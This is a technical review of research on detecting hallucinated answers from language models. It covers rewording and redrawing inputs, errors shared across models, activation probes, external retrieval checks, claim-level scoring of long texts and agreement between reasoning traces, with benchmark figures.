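In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers by whether any equivalent prompt could correct them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using up to 30 rewordings of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings. If any combination produced the right answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation".

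The word "confabulation" is confusing here because Farquhar and colleagues use it for almost the opposite, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from sample to sample. Here, an error is "correctable" if at least one equivalent prompt corrects it and "persistent" if none does.

With about ten rewordings per question, the wrong answers divided as follows:

| Instructions | Correctable | Persistent | No right answer, but doubt expressed at least once |
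|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Some prompts invite "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The 62% figure overstates how many repeated errors a detector could catch by rewording the question. The starting set included errors that vary from sample to sample, and the alternative prompts included changes to the sampling settings, so ordinary resampling would have exposed some of these errors. An error also counted as correctable if just one of many attempts gave the right answer.

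The median share of rewordings that produced a right answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. At 17%, three rewordings would include at least one right answer about 43% of the time, and ten would about 84% of the time. A majority vote over the ten would usually still return the wrong answer. Rewording is therefore more useful for warning that an answer may be wrong than for correcting it.

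Persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, but a single "I don't know" under any of the prompts was enough to remove an error from the persistent group. The model may still have given a confident wrong answer to the original question.

A persistent error in this sense need not be self-consistent. If a model answers "Sydney" to one wording and "Melbourne" to another, the error is persistent because the model never gets the answer right, but a detector that compares the answers can still flag it. Rewording fails to expose an error when every wording leads to the same wrong answer.

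Such errors are common on some tests. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong under every participant's prompt on over a quarter of the GPQA questions. *FirmCORe* (2026), a benchmark about possible collaborations between companies, changes the wording more by asking its questions in two languages. Models gave exactly the same wrong four-part answer in both languages in 21.5% of cases for Qwen3.6 27B, 25.0% for Qwen3.6 Max, 26.2% for Qwen3.7 Plus and 38.8% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma gave two different wrong answers in another 43.3% of cases, so comparing languages would have flagged just over half of the cases it got wrong in both.

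### Redrawing a chart

A reworded question may differ slightly in meaning or contain a hint. Charts avoid this problem, since a program can redraw the same data in another style without changing the correct answer. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban compared eight redrawn versions of a chart with eight sampled answers about one version. Agreement across the redrawn charts had a higher AUROC for all three models, by 0.102 on average. Majority answers were more accurate too:

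| Model | Single answer | Majority of eight samples | Majority of eight redrawn charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| InternVL2 8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the samples used a temperature of 0.7 and the redrawn charts used a temperature of 0. But redrawing the charts raised accuracy by about six percentage points for every model, while random sampling barely raised it.

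Eleven of the fourteen style features had no measurable effect on how often pairs of answers disagreed. Switching between the plotting programs matplotlib and plotly raised the disagreement rate by 0.102 over the background rate, adding or removing labels on the bars raised it by 0.043, and turning the bars sideways raised it by 0.019. The type of variation therefore matters more than the number of variations. Something similar may be true of text, where swapping a few synonyms probably changes less than asking for the same fact from another direction, as SAC3 did with prime numbers.

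Redrawing can't help when the model misreads the chart the same way in every style.

### Do different models make the same mistake?

A second model can expose a repeated error only if it doesn't make the same one. The evidence on how often models share errors appears to conflict. Tan and colleagues found an overlap of only 9.6% between the Qwen and Llama models they compared, while Ding found 67% between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on GPQA.

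The gap narrows if the second figure also includes the questions Claude answered correctly, as the first does for Llama. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 24 of the 46 questions in the comparison, in line with its overall error rate of 52%, Haiku gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those 24, or 42%. The same calculation gives 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25% for Claude Opus 4.7. All three are still well above 9.6%.

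The answer format probably explains much of the rest, because a free-form trivia question has far more possible wrong answers than a GPQA question. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as shared only if Llama repeated it consistently.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models make the same error. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, more than three times the 13% expected from random choice.

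Models sometimes agree because they favour the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a preference for certain letters was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, beyond overall skill. The pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so letter preference probably doesn't explain most shared errors among larger models. The expected rate in Ding's comparison also already allows for it.

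Shared errors can make a vote among models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes didn't show which one.

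### Which models make a good second opinion?

Models with a common origin tend to share more errors. In the HuggingFace data, Kim, Garg and colleagues estimate that two models from the same company agree on a wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture about 8 points more often. Models sold by different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although no public statement linked the two models.

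Accurate models also share more errors with each other. On Helm, the estimated rate is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Using the strongest available model as a checker will give more correct answers, but when that model is wrong, it is more likely to make the same mistake as the first model.

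Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify pairs with fewer shared errors. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much the models' texts had in common with a file-compression program. Let a be the compressed length of whichever text compresses smaller, b that of the other text, and c the compressed length of the two joined together. The distance between the texts is

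$$\frac{c-a}{b}$$

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If the joined text compresses to 220 bytes, the program has found no shared patterns and the distance is 1. If it compresses to 150, the distance is 0.42. Each result was compared with one for scrambled copies of the texts, to exclude similarity that comes only from how often each character appears.

They then measured how often the same models gave matching wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, correcting for how likely other models were to choose each question's wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors fell from 0.167 for the pairs most similar on the compression measure to 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers barely predicted shared errors, which were 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the most different. The compression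 measure may help someone choose a second model, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

Most of these figures come from questions with fixed options. One test with open numerical answers also found strongly shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi estimates, rough calculations such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. If n estimates have errors with an average correlation of r, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

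$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Thirty estimates from different models were worth only 1.65 independent estimates, compared with 1.10 for 30 estimates from a single model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.906. Models from the same family shared no more error than models from different families, unlike in the leaderboard data.

Two models' numerical errors can be correlated even when their answers differ. For example, both can guess far too high but give different numbers, and a detector that compares the numbers would pick up the difference. The low overlap that Tan and colleagues found and the high correlation for Fermi estimates can therefore both be true. For free-form factual questions, though, the evidence that models seldom repeat each other's errors comes largely from one pair of models from 2024.

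### What a second model adds in practice

Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a first model gives 800 correct answers and 60 self-consistent errors. A second model gives different answers for 54 (90%) of the errors and 120 (15%) of the correct answers. If every disagreement is flagged, the 120 correct answers are false alarms, and only 31% of the flagged answers are wrong. A weak second model will cause many such false alarms.

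A second model can also fail by refusing to answer. In the SAC3 tests, rewording the question for GPT-3.5 alone caught 97.0% of the false answers about senators. Zhang, Li and colleagues caught 21.0% when they instead used answers from Falcon 7B and 45.6% with Guanaco 33B, because both open models refused many of the questions. Combining either model with GPT-3.5 caught about 85%, fewer than GPT-3.5 alone. On HotpotQA, however, using Guanaco's answers raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.880.

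The second model also needs to answer before it sees the first model's answer. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) studied six agents that read each other's answers over five rounds. Without protection, false claims spread and multiplied as the agents repeated them. The resulting agreement isn't independent evidence, because some agents are only repeating what they read.

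### Token probabilities and self-assessment

A detector with access to the answering model can use signals other than the answer's text. The simplest is the average probability of the answer's tokens. Another is self-assessment, in which the detector prompts the model to label its own answer true or false. The score, often written P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true".

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Researchers record the activations for answers they have already marked right or wrong, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The table averages the AUROC figures that Tan and colleagues report for four models on SciQ and TriviaQA.

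| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Self-assessment | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

All these signals are weaker on self-consistent errors, but they stay above chance, whereas semantic entropy falls to chance or below. Token probability comes closest to chance, as expected, because a wrong answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability. The probes in the first column had an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary use, because every wrong answer in their training data was a self-consistent error. A working detector has to handle both self-consistent and inconsistent errors, with no label to separate them.

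Asking a model how confident it is isn't clearly better than checking whether its sampled answers agree. Ding compared three signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). These differences are well within the margin of error. In the *FirmCORe* tests, Qwen3.6 27B labelled 90.2% of its Chinese answers "high confidence", and 31.9% of those were wrong.

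Kim, Gal and colleagues found a similar ordering among 14 published methods. Methods that use a model's activations were the best at detecting persistent errors, and those that use its own statements of uncertainty were the worst. When the prompts allowed the model to answer "I don't know", uncertainty-based methods missed, on average, 50% of the remaining persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones. Results varied widely between methods, so these averages predict little about any particular one.

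### Reading a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues combined a probe with a second model. Their cross-model probe gives a verifier model the question and the first model's answer. The verifier doesn't write an answer of its own. A probe reads its activations as it processes the text, and another probe reads those of the first model. The final risk score is a weighted average:

$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

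The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1 and is set to the value that works best on a separate set of labelled answers. When λ is 0.5, a risk of 0.2 from the first model's probe and 0.8 from the verifier's probe give a score of 0.5.

Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other dataset. This approach requires one pass through the verifier, while methods that compare sampled answers from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers.

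They also tried four verifiers on self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on SciQ. That model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Chosen λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Tan and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different model family. Size mattered more in this test. Increasing the verifier from 3 billion parameters to at least 70 billion added about 0.03, while changing family added about 0.01. Much of the gain may therefore come from the larger model being more accurate rather than making different mistakes.

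With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best weight on the verifier was 1, so the score didn't use the first model's activations. This suggests that users could check a commercial model without access to its activations. They would pass its answers to a large open model and run the probe on the open model's activations, though someone would still have to label enough answers to train the probe.

### Misconceptions and the cost of a new subject

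Probes should have an advantage on TruthfulQA, since its questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions and output signals do badly on it. Cho and colleagues trained a probe for each of 11 models using the dataset's right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for the four models on which they also tested other signals.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
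| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The probes read the models' activations for ready-made answers rather than answers the models had written. The results therefore show that the activations differ between true and false answers to these questions, but not that a probe can catch a model's own repeated errors.

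The source of the wrong answers can change the result a great deal, and a model can easily reject a wrong answer that someone else wrote but still accept one it keeps giving. P(True) for Qwen2 7B reached 0.93 to 0.95 on ready-made answers from SciQ and two other ordinary datasets, about as good as a classifier using activations. But Tan and colleagues found that P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.62 on self-consistent errors that the related model Qwen2.5 7B made itself on SciQ.

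Training a probe requires labels, but it may not need many. Cho and colleagues tried a simple rule that averages the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then checks which average a new answer is closer to. For GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the result with all the data. Simple features of the activations that need no labels reached 0.51 to 0.62. CCS, which trains a probe without labels, scored between 0.54 and 0.85 across the four models in the table, below the labelled probe each time.

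Moving a probe to another subject is harder. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Mistral 7B's probe fell from 0.93 to 0.39, so it tended to give correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. On HaluEval, which has a very different format, the probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, yet a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The activations contained the information, but in a different pattern from the one the TruthfulQA probes had learned.

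Training probes on several datasets together raised the five instruction-tuned models' average on a left-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91. The three GPT-2 models hardly improved, staying between 0.50 and 0.56. Probes transferred much better between SciQ and TriviaQA in the tests by Tan and colleagues, perhaps because both datasets contain short factual questions. Developers can't tell in advance how well a probe will transfer, so they need some labelled answers from a new subject to check it there.

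### Checking against outside evidence

All these methods depend on what language models have learned. External checking compares an answer with a document or database, or asks a person who knows the subject. To check "Sydney", a retrieval system would search for the capital of Australia, find a reliable page that names Canberra, and flag the conflict. The result doesn't depend on how often the model repeats "Sydney".

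Kim, Gal and colleagues found that methods that supply external knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, while methods that adjust the model's decoding or review its answers afterwards corrected almost none. The 20% excludes errors that a method failed to flag, so if a method flagged 65% of persistent errors and corrected 20% of those, it would fix 13% of the total.

The 20% is low for methods meant to supply facts the model lacks, and the methods did better on correctable errors than on persistent ones. Kim, Gal and colleagues suggest that the added material often doesn't contain the missing fact. The methods also flagged both kinds of error at similar rates, so they retrieved information even for errors that rewording the question could have fixed.

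External checks can also limit the spread of errors among models. Jamshidi added external claim checking to the system of six agents, along with rules that reduce trust in unreliable agents or isolate them. The share of false claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2%. Since the changes worked together, the reduction can't be attributed to the external checks alone.

A retrieved page may be wrong, and a popular misconception is likely to appear on many pages. If the search returns a page that lists Sydney as Australia's capital, or if the model misreads the page, the error will pass the check. Two pages that copied the same mistake are no more independent than two models that learned it from them.

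## What changes when answers are long or contain reasoning?

A short answer such as "Canberra" is right or wrong as a whole, but a biography can give the right birthplace and the wrong university. To find such errors, a detector has to split the text into separate claims and score each one. This works moderately well, though the splitting causes some mistakes. When answers include reasoning, a detector can compare the reasoning across samples as well as the final answers. That helps a little, but it probably won't expose an error that every sample reaches in the same way.

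### How omission looks like disagreement

Suppose a model knows 30 facts about a chemist and puts ten of them, picked at random, into each biography it writes. Two biographies will share about three facts on average. Each will include facts the other omits, so neither implies the other, and two-way entailment puts them in different clusters. Ten biographies would almost certainly form ten clusters, giving the maximum entropy of 2.30, even if every sentence were true. Extra detail also splits short answers, but in long texts it separates nearly every pair of samples.

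Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues note that when a model regenerates a sentence given the preceding text, the new sentence often changes the subject, for example from the person's family to their profession. The difference then reflects uncertainty about which fact to mention next, not about the facts themselves.

Comparing whole texts still gives a rough idea of their accuracy. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on biographies written by five models. A confidence score based on the semantic entropy of whole biographies correlated with the share of correct claims at 0.31 to 0.47, depending on the model. BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings, reached 0.54 to 0.67. Scoring each claim by how well the other samples supported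 it, then averaging, reached 0.56 to 0.73. Whole-text scores also can't show which claim is wrong.

### Splitting a biography into claims

Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a way to apply semantic entropy to biographies:

1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims.
2. A language model writes six questions that each claim could answer.
3. The original model gives three new, short answers to each question, with the earlier part of the biography in the prompt.
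4. A program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim together.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's risk score.

With four items, the entropy is 0 if all agree and 1.39 if all differ. A claim with full agreement on three questions and none on the other three would score 0.69, the average of the two. Direct questions greatly reduce the omission problem because each new answer has to address the same fact.

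Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They labelled the 150 claims by hand and found 45 false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, the version of P(True) was slightly more accurate after rejecting the riskiest 20% of claims.

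The test had only 45 false and 105 true claims, so an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 if the claims were independent. Claims from the same biography probably aren't independent, which would make the real margin wider.

### The SelfCheckGPT test

SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence directly against the other samples, without using questions. Its test set has 1,908 sentences from 238 passages, and human annotators judged 73% of them at least partly inaccurate. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several versions of the method.

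The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. For false sentences, the area is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are actually false, averaged as the detector flags more sentences. Random flagging scores about 73, the percentage of sentences in the set that are false. For finding accurate sentences, random selection scores about 27.

| How the detector compares a sentence with the samples | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
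|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o as judge, reasoning step by step | 94.1 | 75.0 |

All four are well above chance. GPT-4o may do better partly because it can use its own knowledge of the people described. The passages also come from a GPT-3 model that got most sentences wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors work on newer models whose errors are rarer.

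### Claim-level results on newer models

Bouchard and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote biographies and short texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The researchers drew ten further samples for each text and used a language model to grade the claims against Wikipedia.

They compared three ways of scoring a claim:

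- The support score is the average probability, according to an entailment model, that each of the other samples implies the claim.
- The network score pools the distinct claims from all samples, links each to every text that implies it, and measures how central the claim is in the resulting network.
- The question score turns the claim into one question and measures whether six answers to it agree.

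The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models. Each model's figure comes from the version of the method that did best for that model, so all the figures are slightly inflated.

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.768 | 0.687 |
| Network | 0.773 | 0.685 |
| Question | 0.635 | 0.572 |

The support score did about as well as the network score and is much simpler. For a text with 25 claims, it needs 11 extra model outputs, compared with 176 for the question score. Bouchard and colleagues also found that using more than five samples brought almost no improvement.

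The weak result for questions doesn't refute the 2024 experiment, because Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, about seven per biography, and asked six questions about each instead of one.

A system can use these scores to delete doubtful claims. Keeping only the more confident half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, this removes about 23 false ones and 27 true ones. The remaining text has lost more than a third of the true claims and still contains about five false ones.

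### Errors introduced by splitting and questioning

A single claim can contain too little information to make a good question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Asking for her profession allows several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. Asking whether she was an actor reveals the answer. The full sentence lists all five professions, so it makes a better question with only one correct answer, the complete list. In seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, question scores had a higher AUROC when the questions were made from whole sentences rather than single claims.

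Scoring whole sentences instead of individual claims is less reliable, because one false detail makes a whole sentence false. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. A sentence can get a high support score when the other samples support most of it, even if they don't support the false detail. On biographies, the support score's average AUROC was 0.687 for sentences and 0.768 for claims.

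The method can also miss an error when few of its questions ask about it. Suppose a biography of Anna Holm, an invented chemist, says she taught in Leipzig from 1921, and only the year is wrong. If five of the six questions ask about her subject or the city, and the answers to those five agree, the claim scores at most 0.23, even if every answer about the year is different. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the main source of their method's errors is the difficulty of writing well-targeted questions.

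A question can presuppose the false claim. If Anna Holm never won a Nobel Prize, a model asked "In which year did Anna Holm win the Nobel Prize?" may still give a year, and may give the same one each time. Farquhar and colleagues tell the question writer not to use specific facts from the claim. But the prompt for new answers includes the earlier part of the biography, so if that text mentions the prize, the new answers may rely on it.

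The same dependence exists within a single sample, where each sentence follows from the ones before it. *IUQ* (2026) points out that the usual count of supporting samples ignores this. Its method adjusts a claim's score for the unreliability of earlier claims, using exponentially decaying weights.

### What to do with a sample that omits the fact

Omission becomes a problem again when a detector checks claims directly against other samples, because a sample that doesn't mention a fact neither supports nor contradicts it. The table shows two ways to handle such samples, using invented counts and assuming the entailment model gives every verdict a probability of 1. Higher scores mean more confidence in the claim.

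| Claim | Ten other samples | Average support | Average absence of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and well known | 9 support it, 1 omits it | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| True but obscure | 1 supports it, 9 omit it | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| False, invented once | 10 omit it | 0 | 1.0 |
| False, with rival versions | 4 contradict it, 6 omit it | 0 | 0.6 |

A detector that counts only how often other answers support a claim will score a true but obscure claim almost the same as an invented one. Counting only contradictions instead avoids penalizing the obscure claim, but it also lets through a claim that the model invented in just one answer.

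In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, counting support worked better for all five models on both datasets. Omission seems to be useful evidence, probably because a model is less likely to repeat an invention than a fact it knows well. But the grading may exaggerate how well omission indicates error, if the grader marked true but obscure facts as false because the Wikipedia article left them out.

### When the answers agree but the reasoning conflicts

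A reasoning model writes a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The final answer may be a single word or number that is easy to compare, but the traces that lead to it can contradict each other.

*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model with 7 billion parameters. The model was asked which city has the headquarters of the multinational company founded by Robert Smith, and three of its four answers were New York. In one reasoning trace it moves from Procter & Gamble to a company called "Smith & Nance", in another it names Smith as the founder of a firm that became part of Ogilvy, and in a third it chooses Smith Barney. The majority share is 0.75, even though the model doesn't consistently identify the company.

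Wang and colleagues presented a detector called RACE at the AAAI conference in 2026. It takes one greedy output and five samples at temperature 1. A small language model then reduces each trace to the steps needed to reach its answer, which removes ideas that the model tried and dropped. RACE adds four risk scores with equal weight:

- how strongly the sampled traces contradict the steps of the main trace, with more weight on the steps that matter most to the answer
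- the entropy of the answers, adjusted for how similar the answers in each cluster are
- how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers
- the share of names in the full main trace that are missing from the shortened version

The first score uses contradiction instead of two-way entailment because two valid solutions that use different methods may not imply each other. The same is true of two accurate biographies.

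Wang and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the average AUROC for comparing full traces, for the adjusted answer entropy alone, and for RACE.

| Dataset | Full traces | Answers | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.605 | 0.756 | 0.786 |
| TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.824 | 0.855 |
| NQ-Open | 0.603 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| SQuAD | 0.554 | 0.769 | 0.796 |

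RACE beat the best existing method in 27 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.007 to 0.063. Comparing full traces did much worse than comparing answers. In a follow-up test of five models, however, the shortened traces alone did slightly better than the answers alone on HotpotQA for every model.

### Is the detector really comparing the reasoning?

These results don't prove that agreement between traces is useful in itself. The model that shortens each trace also receives the final answer, so two shortened traces may contradict each other only because they end in different answers.

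Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* by deleting the steps that announce the final answer and leaving the rest of the trace unchanged. RACE's AUROC, averaged across five models, was then 0.70 on MATH-500 maths problems but only 0.52 on GPQA science questions, and 0.58 and 0.59 on two other reasoning benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had designed and tested RACE on factual questions, so the change of subject may explain part of the weakness.

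Zollicoffer and colleagues propose a simpler detector, TRACT, which uses word counts from the traces, such as the number of hedging words, the length of steps and the vocabulary that samples share. With announced answers removed, TRACT averaged 0.68 over the same 20 combinations of model and benchmark, against 0.60 for RACE. Its features for shared vocabulary and repeated names alone reached 0.80 on MATH-500. This is the better evidence that agreement between traces helps find wrong answers, although the remaining steps can still contain the answer.

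Combining TRACT with a measure of answer agreement raised its AUROC further. The published gains are relative to TRACT alone, so they don't show how much the traces would improve a detector that already uses answer agreement.

General-purpose embeddings can miss a decisive difference between reasoning traces, as they can between short answers. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 403 pairs of maths traces that ended in different answers. An embedding model gave 308 of these pairs a similarity above 0.95.

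Muhammed and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT and related detectors on complete solutions to 998 maths competition problems. They conclude that the detectors are good at finding wrong solutions but bad at recognizing right ones. However, 86% of the solutions were wrong or flawed, so random flagging would score about 86 for finding them. The detector based on word frequencies scored 85.7, no better than chance. By their labels, 38 of the 175 solutions with a correct final answer contained errors in the steps, so a detector that flags flawed reasoning will also flag some correct answers.

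Confidence signals have also done little to improve the choice of a final answer. Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples that looked more confident, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 results was a statistically significant improvement on a plain majority vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time.

### One mistaken step in every sample

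Suppose a shop raises a price of $80 by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. The correct result is $75, but a model that assumes the two changes cancel out will answer $80, however carefully it carries out the remaining steps. Ten samples that make this assumption will agree in both reasoning and answer. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which one unsupported step leads through a long and persuasive trace to a confident wrong answer.

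*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence that repeated wrong answers come from the same mistake. It sampled 32 solutions to each of a set of competition maths problems and used a language model to judge whether pairs of wrong solutions made the same basic mistake. On the 127 problems with suitable errors, solutions with the same wrong answer were more likely to share a mistake than solutions with different wrong answers. This could help explain why Althoubi found more matching errors when models reasoned. However, the judge could see the final answers, which may have biased it towards attributing matching answers to the same mistake.

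Comparing traces should help least when every sample gives the same wrong answer, because the traces agree too. Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for these questions, so their figures don't show whether RACE catches any of these errors. Of RACE's four scores, only the share of names missing from the shortened trace doesn't depend on other samples. Used alone, that score had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.57 on HotpotQA.
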